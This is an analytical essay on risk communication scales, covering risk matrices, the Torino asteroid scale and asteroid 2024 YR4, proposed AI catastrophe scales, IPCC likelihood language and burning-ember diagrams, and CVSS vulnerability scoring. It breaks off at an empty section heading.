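Readers can understand likelihood and severity shown separately, at least for simple comparisons. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments that tested grids based on the UK register with 2,699 members of the public. In the first, people who saw a standard grid correctly answered an average of 6.8 of 8 basic questions, such as which of two flood risks was more likely. They did much worse on harder questions about how much the risks differed, averaging 7.6 out of 18. People who read a short paragraph instead averaged 7.2 on these questions, and the difference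 wasn't statistically significant.

The numbers on the axes mattered more than the grid. In the second experiment, the researchers told everyone that each category was five times the one below it. Some participants saw categories numbered 1 to 5, while others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The average score on the harder questions was 7.6 with the first numbering and 10.4 with the second. The improvement remained when the researchers left out questions people could answer by reading a number off the axis.

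This suggests a possible remedy for avalanche readers who imagine equal steps between levels, but the factor separating the levels must be known. In the UK register, the likelihood categories rise fivefold at each step, but the impact scale only ranks impacts from lower to higher. Numbering the impact axis from 1 to 625 would imply ratios that nobody has measured.

Colours bring back some of the problems of a single level. In studies by the Winton Centre, the Cambridge risk communication institute where Sutherland and colleagues worked, people preferred to move a risk from one colour to another, and highly numerate people were the most likely to have this preference. The centre recommends leaving colours out when the aim is to inform rather than persuade.

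Without a combined level, readers have to weigh likelihood against severity themselves, and they may not all do it the same way. An organisation that must decide when to evacuate or shut down a plant still needs a rule for which combinations require action. If it publishes that rule alongside the two ratings, people who disagree with the decision can see whether they dispute the likelihood, the severity or the rule.

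## The Torino asteroid scale and proposals to copy it for AI

Astronomers also combine likelihood and severity into one level when they warn of asteroids, but they calculate both first. Their Torino scale runs from 0 to 10. Richard Binzel, a planetary scientist at MIT, developed it during the 1990s, a decade of false alarms. In March 1998 the New York Post ran the headline "Kiss your asteroid goodbye" about one asteroid, and astronomers later announced that another might hit Earth but quickly retracted the warning, according to TerraDaily's *Asteroid Danger Scale Developed* (1999). The International Astronomical Union endorsed the scale in 1999.

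NASA publishes the current wording, here in shortened form:

| Level | Zone | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White: no hazard | Effectively no chance of collision, or an object too small to matter |
| 1 | Green: normal | Routine discovery; collision extremely unlikely |
| 2 | Yellow: meriting attention by astronomers | Somewhat close pass; collision very unlikely |
| 3 | Yellow | At least a 1% chance of a collision capable of localized destruction |
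| 4 | Yellow | At least a 1% chance of a collision capable of regional devastation |
| 5 | Orange: threatening | Serious but uncertain threat of regional devastation |
| 6 | Orange | Serious but uncertain threat of global catastrophe |
| 7 | Orange | Unprecedented but uncertain threat of global catastrophe within a century |
| 8 | Red: certain collision | Localized destruction |
| 9 | Red | Regional devastation |
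| 10 | Red | Global climatic catastrophe |

### How probability and energy fix the level

In Binzel's *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale* (2000), the level depends on the probability of a collision and the energy the object would bring with it. That energy is half the object's mass times the square of its speed:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$$

A rocky asteroid 55 metres across has a mass of roughly 230,000 tonnes. If it struck at 17 kilometres per second, it would release about as much energy as 8 million tonnes of TNT. Mass grows with the cube of the diameter, so an asteroid twice as wide would release eight times as much.

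An asteroid's energy determines whether the damage would be local, regional or global, and the probability of a collision determines which level applies within that category. An asteroid that could cause local damage reaches level 3 at a probability of 1% and level 8 above 99%. It can't reach level 4 or 9, however likely the collision, because it is too small to cause regional damage.

Astronomers read the level off a technical plot of the two quantities. *Communicating about Cosmic Catastrophes* describes this plot as unsuitable for the public. The boundaries between levels can slope, unlike the edges of cells in a risk matrix. Objects under about 20 metres stay at level 0 whatever their probability of impact. Above that size, the probability needed to reach level 1 starts at about 1 in 1,000 and falls as the objects get larger, according to *2024 YR4* (2026). One asteroid about 100 metres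 wide reached level 1 with a probability of 1 in 8,300.

The levels still don't rank asteroids by expected harm, which was Cox's test for risk matrices. A level 8 asteroid is certain to hit but may destroy only a patch of desert. A level 7 asteroid will probably miss, but its expected death toll could be far higher because it could cause a global catastrophe. Binzel acknowledged in 2000 that no single ranking could perfectly represent a problem with several dimensions.

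### Three centres, one asteroid

NASA, the European Space Agency (ESA) and a group in Italy called NEODyS each calculate impact probabilities independently. Asteroid 2024 YR4, discovered on 27 December 2024, was an unusually public test of their work. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, describes how they rated it.

The three centres' first estimates were all close to 0.05% and within 20% of one another, but they fell on either side of the boundary between levels 0 and 1. NASA therefore put the asteroid at level 0, while ESA and NEODyS put it at level 1. At the peak in February the estimates were further apart, at 3.1% from NASA, 2.8% from ESA and 2.3% from NEODyS, but all three corresponded to level 3.

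NASA and ESA came close to a larger split in late January, when NASA put the probability of impact at 0.5% and ESA put it at 0.99%. If ESA's figure had been slightly higher, its rules would have put the asteroid at level 3 while NASA's estimate still put it at level 1. The estimates also involve some judgement. The centres gave less weight to observations that came without an error estimate, and excluded some that relied on outdated star catalogues. As the probability neared 1%, they agreed to check one another's data while keeping their own methods, so their later agreement wasn't completely independent.

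These disagreements are much easier to resolve than those between avalanche forecasters, because they don't depend on how anyone interprets a word like "some". Each centre can see the others' numbers and trace a difference to particular observations, and a few more nights of telescope data usually settle it.

### Misreadings and the rewording of 2005

Astronomers' agreement didn't stop other people from misunderstanding the scale. In 1999 the Los Angeles Times' *The Odds of Getting Hit by an Asteroid* said a zero meant a collision was impossible, although level 0 also covers very small chances.

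The original wording caused more trouble. Level 1 was headed "events meriting careful monitoring", and levels 2 to 4 "events meriting concern". Astronomers understood "careful monitoring" to mean that somebody should keep tracking the object. Binzel told Rayl (2005), in *Astronomers Revise Torino Scale Asteroid Advisory System*, that the public took it to mean astronomers were worried. Chapman and Mulligan (2002), in *NEO Impact Hazard Scales in the Context of Other Hazard Scales*, had already pointed out that monitoring is a job for astronomers, and that the scale didn't tell ordinary people what to do.

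A second scale, the Palermo scale, added to the confusion. It is meant for specialists and compares an asteroid's chance of impact with the background chance that a random object of that size will hit in the same period. In July 2002 the asteroid 2002 NT7 became the first to score above zero on the Palermo scale, and British and American news media presented this as an alarming record. On the Torino scale, the asteroid was near the boundary between 0 and 1.

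Astronomers published new wording for the Torino scale in late 2004 and publicised it in April 2005, leaving the calculations unchanged. Level 1 became "normal", a routine discovery that gives the public no cause for concern, and levels 2 to 4 became "meriting attention by astronomers". At levels 3 and 4, the new text adds that the public and officials should pay attention if the encounter is less than a decade away. It also states that further observations will most likely bring the object down to level 0.

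That last addition was partly about trust. In *Impact risk scale revised* (Adler, 2005), Donald Yeomans, who ran NASA's asteroid programme, said that people saw NASA predict an impact one day and withdraw the prediction the next. With the new wording, astronomers could point out that they had already predicted the level would fall.

Nobody seems to have tested whether the public understood the new text better. A 2014 workshop of the International Asteroid Warning Network found probabilistic scales of limited value with non-experts and recommended a scale without probabilities (IAWN 2016), but the Torino scale remained in use. Wier (2026) has planned interviews and a survey on how the public perceives asteroid risk, but for now the evidence consists mostly of news reports.

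### The rise and fall of 2024 YR4

NASA's estimates for an impact on 22 December 2032 changed as follows, according to Borzych and NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025):

| Date | Probability | NASA's level |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | About 0.05% | 0, then 1 |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% | 1 |
| 27 January | Just over 1% | 3 |
| 18 February | 3.1% | 3 |
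| 19 February | 1.5% | 3 |
| 20 February | 0.28% | 1 |
| 24 February | 0.004% | 0 |

Astronomers who study the size and composition of asteroids missed the rise to level 1 because they don't normally watch the risk lists. NASA's infrared telescope in Hawaii could have observed the asteroid until 2 January, but its observers hadn't heard about it. In 2025 NASA's planetary defence office and the International Asteroid Warning Network were still discussing an automatic alert for astronomers like these. The network's NASA staff tried out an alert system that April.

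The level 3 rating prompted a much bigger response. On 29 January the warning network formally notified the United Nations, the first time it had done so outside an exercise. ESA was "showered with media inquiries", and more than 75 news reports appeared over the next four weeks. ESA advised its partners to point out that a 1% chance of impact was also a 99% chance of a miss. NASA asked other organisations not to publish maps of where the asteroid might land, because the estimates were still rough and the risk would probably soon disappear.

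Some reports misread the scale. FOX 29's *Earth is in the clear* described a "3-out-of-10 threat", as if the asteroid were three-tenths of the way to the worst outcome, and later said the asteroid had "fallen off" the scale, though it was at level 0. Universe Today's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Was Earth's First Real-Life Defense Test* coloured levels 3 and 4 orange and labelled them "concerning" and "threatening". On the actual scale both levels are yellow, and since 2005 their heading has referred only to attention by astronomers.

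But the encounter was less than eight years away, so the definition of level 3 did call for public attention, and the amount of coverage was not in itself a misunderstanding. If anything, the public heard too little about how difficult a deflection would have been. In Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth’s Defenses*, Patrick Michel, who leads an ESA mission on asteroid deflection, said that it would have left no room for error. Experts hadn't really said so because they were fairly sure the risk would go away.

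The level also didn't determine what officials did. An international group of space agencies has guidelines for when to start planning a deflection mission: an impact within 50 years, a probability above 1% and a diameter above 50 metres. The best estimates for 2024 YR4 met all three criteria, but on 5 February the group decided to wait until the asteroid faded from view in April or May, because astronomers would know more by then and the delay would do little harm.

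### Apophis and the missing date

Only one asteroid has reached a higher level. Apophis, then called 2004 MN4, spent part of a week in December 2004 at level 4. Its probability of impact peaked at 2.7%, lower than 2024 YR4's, but Apophis is about 335 metres wide, while 2024 YR4 is about 60. Binzel said in Live Science's *'Just the tip of the iceberg'* (2025) that Apophis would have gone to level 9 if a collision had become certain, whereas 2024 YR4 could only have gone to level 8. Further tracking lowered Apophis to level 1 by April 2005 and eventually to 0.

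The possible impact of Apophis was in 2029, then about 25 years away, so under the revised wording it didn't yet merit public attention. 2024 YR4 did, despite its lower level. The calculation of the level ignores the time remaining, and only the text for each level accounts for it. A reader who sees only a 3 for 2024 YR4 and a 4 for Apophis will therefore think Apophis was the more urgent case. Binzel had recommended in 2000 that astronomers always report the date with the level.

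### When the level moves but the danger doesn't

A rising avalanche level usually means that the mountain has changed, perhaps because snow has fallen or wind has built up new slabs. The orbit of 2024 YR4, by contrast, was essentially the same on 24 February as on 18 February, but astronomers knew more about it. Binzel said, in remarks quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, that the true probability of an impact is either zero or one, and any number in between measures uncertainty.

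New observations narrowed the range of positions the asteroid could be in, which raised the probability of impact until the range no longer included the Earth. Suppose that, on the day of the encounter, the asteroid could be anywhere along a stretch 100 times as wide as the Earth, with every position equally likely. The chance of impact is 1%. New observations then cut the stretch in half. If the Earth is still inside it, the chance rises to 2%, and if not, it falls to zero. These two outcomes were equally likely beforehand, so 1% was a fair estimate. The probability of impact can double several times in this way before falling to zero, even for an asteroid that is going to miss. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) calls this pattern expected and well understood.

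Large rises should still be rare. If the estimates are sound, at most about one in 60 asteroids that start at 0.05% should ever reach 3.1%. If more did, the starting figure would have been too low.

A fall to level 0 therefore doesn't show that the earlier level was a mistake, although Binzel complained that many reporters would describe it as one. It doesn't show that the level was right either. If the peak impact probabilities for Apophis and 2024 YR4 were both accurate, there was about a 94% chance that both asteroids would miss. Two misses would also be likely if those probabilities were several times too high.

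Brian Marsden, an astronomer who tracked asteroid orbits, thought the scale was fatally flawed because it didn't account for how uncertain an orbit was. The numbers for Apophis had jumped "all over the place from day to day", he told Adler. He proposed ignoring an object until astronomers had tracked it for at least 1% of the time left before the possible impact. For 2024 YR4, that would have meant waiting about a month, until late January, roughly when it reached level 3. His rule would have avoided the early changes of level but not the February headlines. Anyone who followed it strictly would also have ignored the asteroid when it was brightest and easiest to study.

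More telescopes will also produce more alerts without any increase in danger. Two new observatories alone should find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as existing surveys do, and some of those objects will be rated above level 0 for a few weeks. Someone who counted alerts from year to year might wrongly conclude that the risk of an impact was rising.

### Levels defined by the action they require

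The scale's simplicity has attracted people who worry about other catastrophes. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*, propose six colours, from white to purple, for threats to civilisation or human survival. The colour depends on the probability of a catastrophe over the next 100 years or, if that is unknown, on how much preventive action the risk requires. They rate AI red, full-scale nuclear war and synthetic biology orange, natural pandemics and global warming yellow, and asteroids green.

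They argue for the second rule on the grounds that the right amount of prevention often depends little on the exact probability. If a 5% and a 20% chance of human extinction would both justify an all-out effort, experts can agree on the effort without agreeing on the probability. A level defined this way also gives governments something to act on, which Chapman and Mulligan found lacking in the original Torino scale.

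The argument works only if the same action is required across the whole range of the experts' estimates. Someone who thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in a million won't ask for the same precautions as someone who thinks it is one in ten. Even two experts with the same estimate may choose different colours, because the required action also depends on whether prevention would work and how much would be sacrificed for it, and one of them might consider a halt to AI development a small sacrifice while the other considers it a disaster.

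On the Torino scale, an asteroid's impact probability and energy determine its level, and the advice depends on the level. An official who thinks the asteroid 2024 YR4 didn't warrant a meeting can still accept that it was at level 3. If a scale defines its levels by the action required, people who disagree about policy will also disagree about the level, and the public can't tell whether experts are divided over the danger or over what to do about it.

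Turchin and Denkenberger propose that a group of experts gather the evidence and announce the colour. They don't report a trial in which separate groups rated the same risks, and there are reasons to expect poor agreement. Raters may adjust the colour for severity and other factors, and the risks are loosely defined. One reader of their post asked which kind of global warming they meant, since some warming is almost certain. Even with pictures and videos, the safety analysts at the airbag factory disagreed about forklifts.

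### A Torino scale for AI

The physicist Tommaso Dorigo proposed a closer copy on the website Science 2.0, after signing an open letter that called for a moratorium on AI development. He would rate each AI threat by likelihood and severity and convert the two into an index from 0 to 10. His likelihood bands have numbers:

| Likelihood | Probability |
|---|---|
| Very low | Up to 0.01% |
| Low | 0.01% to 1% |
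| Medium | 1% to 10% |
| High | 10% to 50% |
| Very high | 50% or more |

Severity has three levels: limited effects, major disruption to society, and a threat to humanity's existence. An existential threat gets an index of 9 if its likelihood is very low and 10 otherwise. A threat of major disruption gets from 4 (very low likelihood) to 8 (high likelihood), and one with limited effects gets from 0 to 4.

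Two people who agreed on likelihood and severity could still arrive at different numbers, because Dorigo gives no value for major disruption with a very high likelihood and doesn't specify how 5, 6 and 7 are divided between the two likelihood bands that fall between 4 and 8. Likelihood has almost no effect on the score for an existential threat, which gets a 10 whether its probability is 0.02% or 90%. On the Torino scale, an asteroid capable of ending civilisation gets a 10 only when a collision is practically certain.

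More careful rules could fix these faults, but the inputs would still be a problem. Dorigo assessed seven threats himself, including disruption of the stock market, autonomous weapons and a superintelligence with goals opposed to humanity's. He had little information about weapons and chose to "err on the side of caution", so a less cautious rater might have rated them differently. Several of the threats also have no clear test for whether they have happened. People could easily agree on whether an asteroid hit the Earth on 22 December 2032, but they could look back on the same decade and disagree about whether AI had caused a "persistent loss of trust in news".

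Dorigo himself calls his assessments "totally arbitrary" and warns against using them to allocate resources. He wants people to argue about the numbers, and a semi-quantitative list may be better for that than a general expression of worry. But a reader who knows the asteroid scale could easily assume that a 10 for AI is based on the same kind of calculation.

Changes in an AI index would also be harder to interpret than changes in a Torino rating. An asteroid's rating changes as new observations improve knowledge of an orbit that stays nearly the same. An AI index might rise because developers had released more capable systems or because researchers had learned more about existing ones. Unless the rater explained which, the public couldn't tell whether the danger had grown or had been there all along.

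### Four levels of safety

Crawford's *What does it mean for AI to be “safe”?* does without numbers for probability and harm. It sorts technologies into four levels, with 1 as the most dangerous, the reverse of the usual order:

| Level | Description | Usual access | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | So dangerous that nobody can use it safely | Generally banned | The most dangerous pathogens |
| 2 | Safe only with great care | Trained professionals | Flying an airliner |
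| 3 | Safe unless someone is reckless or malicious | Anyone, perhaps with a licence | Driving a car |
| 4 | So safe that nobody can cause serious harm with it | Everyone | Many household items |

Two people rating a familiar technology would probably agree most of the time. Accident records help, but raters can also look up who is allowed to use the technology. A level chosen that way mostly restates the law, so it can't show whether the law is too strict or too lax. Crawford notes that access rules also reflect how useful a technology is, and that safety depends on the surrounding laws and culture as well as the technology itself.

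AI has no settled law or long accident record on which to base a danger level. Crawford puts the view that any advanced AI would take over the world at level 1. He puts the apparent position of leading AI companies, which favour access through a controlled online service, at level 2. People who mainly fear a terrorist with an AI system are thinking of level 3. These groups can choose different levels for the same systems because they expect different things of future ones.

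Crawford wants to stop people from misunderstanding each other, and the levels do help. Someone who calls AI safe because experts can control it and someone who calls it dangerous because criminals could misuse it may both be describing level 3. But nobody is responsible for assigning the level, and "AI" covers everything from spam filters to systems that don't exist yet. AI developers' own thresholds concern only whether a particular model has a particular ability, so two raters at least examine the same thing.

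## The climate panel's likelihood words and risk levels

Dorigo's likelihood bands came with numbers, so two people who called a threat's likelihood "low" would at least mean the same range. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, has long defined its likelihood words with numbers too. It also publishes a diagram that rates climate risks at one of four levels, but the general definitions of those levels contain no numbers.

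### A "serious possibility"

American intelligence analysts tried to tie words to odds decades earlier, prompted by a misunderstanding that Sherman Kent describes in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In March 1951 the board he sat on issued an estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the planner because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds.

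Kent then asked the other board members, who had worked over the text together, what odds they had in mind. Each gave different odds, ranging from 20/80 to 80/20. Measured inter-rater agreement on that estimate would have been perfect, because they had all approved the same phrase. This was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent wondered whether the board had only seemed to agree on the others.

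He and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table of phrases and odds. They began with eleven phrases, but decided that the evidence could never support such fine distinctions. Their second attempt started from the odds and had five steps:

| Phrase | Chance | Give or take about |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
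| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

The table leaves a gap between 12% and 20%, so an analyst who thought an attack had a 15% chance would have no phrase for it. Kent reserved "possible", without any adjective, for important events whose odds nobody could estimate.

The intelligence agencies never officially adopted the table. Kent called his opponents "poets", but admitted that they had one strong argument. Many readers ignore definitions, so even a carefully chosen phrase may not convey the writer's meaning.

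Later evidence mostly supports the poets. Smart Bear's blog post *For probabilities, use Fermi numbers, not words* cites a study by Scott Barclay in which officers who knew Kent's scale still strayed outside its ranges half the time. Wark's survey from Kent's time, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" and some equivalents, but much disagreement on other expressions. Avalanche professionals disagree even about "likely". *Vague verbiage in forecasting* cites a survey by Good Judgment, a forecasting company, about the phrase "distinct possibility", which the US national security adviser had used on the eve of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Readings ranged from 21% to 84%, almost the same spread as on Kent's board.

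### Likelihood and confidence

The IPCC went further than Kent managed to and gave all its authors one list. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out these terms, which the panel kept for its sixth report:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
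| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may also use "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%).

The panel's ranges overlap, unlike Kent's bands. An outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". This lets an author who knows only that the chance is at least 66% write "likely". But a reader may reasonably assume that the authors would have written "very likely" if they could, and so take "likely" to mean between 66% and 90%. Mastrandrea and colleagues describe the boundaries as "fuzzy", and prefer authors to give the range or probability distribution when they have enough information.

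The panel has a separate scale for confidence, with five levels from "very low" to "very high". Likelihood is how probable an outcome is, while confidence is how well supported a finding is. For example, a statistician can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. IPCC authors judge confidence from the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and how well it agrees (low, medium or high). They have no fixed table for combining the two judgements, so two author teams could rate both the same and still state different levels of confidence.

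The confidence scale has no numbers, and Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading it as a probability. A hurried reader could still easily take "low confidence" in a finding about a disaster to mean that the disaster is improbable.

Authors should normally use a likelihood word only when their confidence is high or very high. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should just say so. The guidance also recommends that team members write down their own assessments before discussing them, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it.

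### How the public reads "very likely"

The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested whether the public understands the likelihood words as the IPCC means them. They published a first experiment, done in the United States, in 2009, and results from 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages in 2014. Participants read sentences from IPCC reports and gave the probability they thought each conveyed. Some saw only the likelihood word, while others saw it with its numerical range beside it.

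One sentence stated that heat waves and heavy rain would "very likely" continue to become more frequent. According to Fordham University, where Budescu worked, only a small minority of participants gave a figure above 90%, and the vast majority took the phrase to mean around 70%. A 70% chance leaves a 30% chance that the outcome doesn't happen, which is at least three times what the panel meant.

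In the 2014 study of about 10,000 people, only 27% interpreted the words as the IPCC does, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. People generally gave estimates too close to 50%, underestimating high probabilities and overestimating low ones. Printing the probability range beside the word raised the share of correct readings to 40%. The improvement was greatest for the most extreme words, where the share doubled.

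Some of the low score comes from differences in the widths of the ranges. "Likely" covers 34 percentage points and "virtually certain" covers one, so a reader who answers 97% for "virtually certain" counts as wrong despite being nearly right. Guesses for a word at the top of the scale can also be too low by more than they can be too high, which pulls the average towards the middle. But neither effect explains why so many people put "very likely" at 70%.

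Even with the range printed in front of them, 60% still gave answers outside it. They can't all have misunderstood the word. Some may have skipped the number, and others may have answered with their own opinion of the claim. The American experiments found that readings varied with people's ideology and their beliefs about climate change, and one of the researchers on the 2014 study said that opinions coloured people's perceptions. Better definitions can't do much about that. Mastrandrea and colleagues say that readers may also adjust what a likelihood word means according to how bad the outcome would be. If so, some readers are treating severity as part of likelihood, although the IPCC keeps the two separate.

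The pattern was very similar across the countries, but its strength can vary. *Lost in translation*, which compared the British and Chinese publics, found that British interpretations of the likelihood words differed somewhat from the IPCC's ranges, while Chinese interpretations differed much more and varied more from person to person.

IPCC authors reacted differently to the 2014 study. Shreekant Gupta, who coordinated a chapter on risk and uncertainty, told Verma, Howgego and Padma that the panel would do well to consider it carefully. N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft a summary for policymakers, saw no reason for change, on the grounds that officials from 195 countries had understood the descriptions and none had seriously objected. The lack of objections is weak evidence of understanding, because someone who misreads "very likely" as 70% has no reason to object. The State Department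 planner discovered his mistake about Yugoslavia only because he happened to ask.

### Four colours against warming

The diagram of risk levels first appeared in the IPCC's 2001 report. It shows bars for different kinds of climate risk beside a temperature scale, and each bar's colour deepens as the temperature rises. People call the bars "burning embers". The original five covered threatened systems such as coral reefs, extreme weather, the uneven distribution of harm, total global harm, and large single events such as the collapse of an ice sheet. The authors left out green because they didn't want to suggest that any amount of warming was safe.

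The 2001 diagram had white, yellow and red, and the 2014 report added purple. Marbaix, Magnan and colleagues (2025), in *Climate change risks illustrated by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)*, give the definitions in use since then, here in shortened form:

| Level | Colour | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Undetectable | White | No impacts that scientists can detect and attribute to climate change |
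| Moderate | Yellow | Impacts that they can detect and attribute with at least medium confidence |
| High | Red | Severe and widespread impacts, judged high on one or more criteria |
| Very high | Purple | Very high risk of severe impacts that are largely irreversible or come from persistent hazards, with limited ability to adapt |

The criteria are the size of the consequences (including whether they are reversible), their likelihood, their timing or persistence, and people's ability to respond. The authors weigh these without a formula. One criterion can be enough for "high", so the colour red doesn't show whether a risk is very probable or very severe. A level from a risk matrix doesn't show this either, but the matrix does fix which combinations of probability and severity give each level.

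The levels also measure different things. To move a risk from white to yellow, scientists have to detect harm and trace it to climate change, which depends partly on how much research they have done. The boundary between yellow and red depends on how severe the harm is, and the boundary between red and purple also depends on whether the harm is permanent and how much adaptation is possible. A poorly studied region could therefore stay white while suffering damage, and turn yellow later because scientists had collected more data.

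### How experts place the transitions

For each bar, a group of experts decides the temperatures at which the risk starts and finishes moving from one level to the next, and the colours blend between those two points. *Burning Embers* (2020), by Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues, explains how the method developed. In 2001 the chapter's authors settled the transitions by consensus at their meetings, using broad temperature ranges, and didn't document how. In 2014 authors from across the report identified 102 key risks, which a chapter team grouped into eight categories and used to check its judgements. That team also began to state its confidence in each transition.

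The IPCC's 2019 report on land introduced a formal protocol. Eight authors from different chapters, regions and disciplines took part, and worked from a shared database of more than 300 articles. They first agreed on some numerical thresholds. For example, a risk counted as moderate if it was likely to harm fewer than a million people, or between 50 and 300 million hectares. They then placed the transitions in three rounds:

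1. Each expert gave a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate for every transition, with reasons.
2. The experts saw one another's answers without names and could revise their own, usually after rereading the literature where they differed.
3. They discussed each transition with a facilitator until they reached consensus.

For the stability of the food supply, the experts' answers moved closer together between the first and second rounds at two of the three transitions, but hardly changed at the transition from moderate to high. The group narrowed its range for "very high" during the discussion by agreeing on what counted as adaptation and as a limit to it, so part of the earlier spread came from differing definitions. The experts also had to balance precision against confidence, because a narrower temperature range is more useful to policymakers but harder to be sure of.

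A report on the oceans in the same year used scores instead. For different kinds of coast, it rated nine factors, such as flooding, building density and sea defences, and converted the total score into a colour. Anyone can check the sum, but adding scores assumes that the steps between them are equal, and Zommers and colleagues accept that the link between the totals and actual risk needs more validation.

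The land protocol seems the better of the two because it records disagreement before group discussion removes it. Zommers and colleagues, several of whom had worked on these reports, claim only that it may have reduced bias. They don't describe a trial in which a second panel rated the same articles, which would directly test whether the colours depend on who is on the panel. The reasons for a transition can also be hard to recover. Marbaix and colleagues collected every ember published up to the IPCC's sixth report and found that some chapters explained each transition, while others left the reasons scattered or inaccessible.

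### New evidence or new raters?

The transitions between risk levels have generally moved to lower temperatures. One comparison, cited by Zommers and colleagues, found that the average midpoint between moderate and high risk fell from 2.85°C of warming in the 2001 assessment to 1.5°C in the one based on the 2007 report. The biggest change was for large single events, where the temperature for high risk fell from about 5.5°C above pre-industrial levels in 2001 to below 2°C by 2018.

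The raters changed too. Only two of the 2007 chapter's nineteen authors had worked on its 2001 counterpart. If the new team was more worried, all five bars could have moved down together without any new evidence. Because the same people placed all the bars, the fact that most moved in the same direction is weaker support than it looks.

Still, the details suggest that new evidence was the main cause. The bars didn't all move together. The one for threatened systems stayed fairly stable, and the one for extreme weather moved slightly towards higher temperatures in 2014. The bar for large single events also kept shifting under several author teams, who could cite findings that ice sheets had shrunk during an earlier warm period, when the world was at most 2°C warmer than before industrialisation, and that part of the West Antarctic ice sheet may already be in the early stages of instability.

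Small shifts are much harder to interpret. The 2001 report used temperature ranges a degree or more wide, so a later difference of a few tenths of a degree may mean nothing. The definitions also changed. Zommers and colleagues think the 2014 requirement to attribute harm to climate change probably contributed to the lower rating for extreme weather at low levels of warming. They conclude that scientific advances explain most of the differences between reports, but say their paper does not fully analyse the causes. A new panel could help identify the causes by rating only the literature available in 2001. If it reproduced the 2001 colours, the later changes would have to come from the evidence or the definitions.

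### The proposal to use the IPCC's words for AI risk

In *AIS terminology proposal*, Egg Syntax (2024) suggested that AI safety researchers adopt the IPCC's likelihood words, especially when discussing risk in public. The pseudonymous author argues that much public disagreement comes from honest confusion, and that the terms have held up through thirty years of use in a controversial field. Egg Syntax often prefers plain numbers and proposes the standard terms for cases where words read more naturally.

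But thirty years of use doesn't show that readers understand the words, and Budescu's experiments suggest that most don't. Egg Syntax invites writers to link to the post as a reference for what the terms mean. A commenter's suggestion to print the range or estimate in brackets after the word is better. It is close to what worked in the 2014 study, although the rise there, from 27% to 40%, was modest. If a researcher wrote that a catastrophe was "very likely" without giving a number, many readers would probably think of 70%.

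Low probabilities cause more trouble. Egg Syntax's main worry about the IPCC terms is that AI researchers sometimes need more extreme values than the list provides. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers both 1 in 100 and 1 in a billion, and for human extinction the difference is enormous. The experiments suggest that the public would overestimate such a risk. Kent worried that officials would make the opposite mistake. He thought that calling an important event with a 30% chance "improbable" would sound far more dismissive than the analyst intended. Both could be right, since a reader can overestimate a probability and still dismiss the risk.

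Other commenters pointed to lists without overlaps, such as the yardstick that British government departments use. Egg Syntax leans towards the IPCC's version because a researcher is more likely to want to say "at least 66%" than "between 56% and 70%". That is a fair point about writers, but the experiments tested readers and did not show that overlapping ranges are easier to understand.

The proposal also adopts the IPCC's likelihood words but not its confidence scale or the rules for choosing between the two. Experts disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe, and they have no record of past cases. Under the IPCC's rules, an author in that position would probably have to write "limited evidence, low agreement" and leave out the likelihood word.

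## Two tests of agreement in computer security and AI law

Computer security has a long record of cases, unlike the forecasting of AI catastrophes. By January 2025, public databases held about 191,000 ratings of software flaws under version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The European Union's AI Act also sorts systems into risk classes, but its main duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, so few companies have had to defend a classification.

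### From eight answers to one score

A CVSS rater doesn't choose the danger level directly. Under version 3.1, the rater answers eight questions about a flaw, called metrics:

| Metric | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | From how far away can an attacker exploit the flaw? | Network, adjacent, local, physical |
| Attack complexity | Does success depend on conditions the attacker can't control? | Low, high |
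| Privileges required | What access does the attacker need beforehand? | None, low, high |
| User interaction | Does another person have to take part? | None, required |
| Scope | Can the damage spread beyond the flawed component's security boundary? | Unchanged, changed |
| Confidentiality, integrity, availability (three metrics) | How badly does each suffer? | None, low, high |

Each answer has a fixed numerical weight, and a formula turns the weights into a score from 0.0 to 10.0. A score of 0.0 means no severity. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are labelled "low", 4.0 to 6.9 "medium", 7.0 to 8.9 "high" and 9.0 to 10.0 "critical".

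The answers can combine in 2,592 ways, and the formula gives each combination one of 101 possible scores. The rater supplies only words such as "low" and "required", yet a score of 7.8 looks like a measurement to within about 1%. The official examples give 7.8 to a flaw in Adobe Acrobat and 8.8 to a similar one in Google Chrome. The ratings differ in only one answer, "local" for Acrobat and "network" for Chrome, so one debatable word moves the score by ten steps of 0.1. The formula also does arithmetic on ranked categories, so the objection to multiplying scores in a risk matrix applies to it too. Earlier critics complained that nobody had justified the formula empirically or theoretically.

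### What 196 users chose

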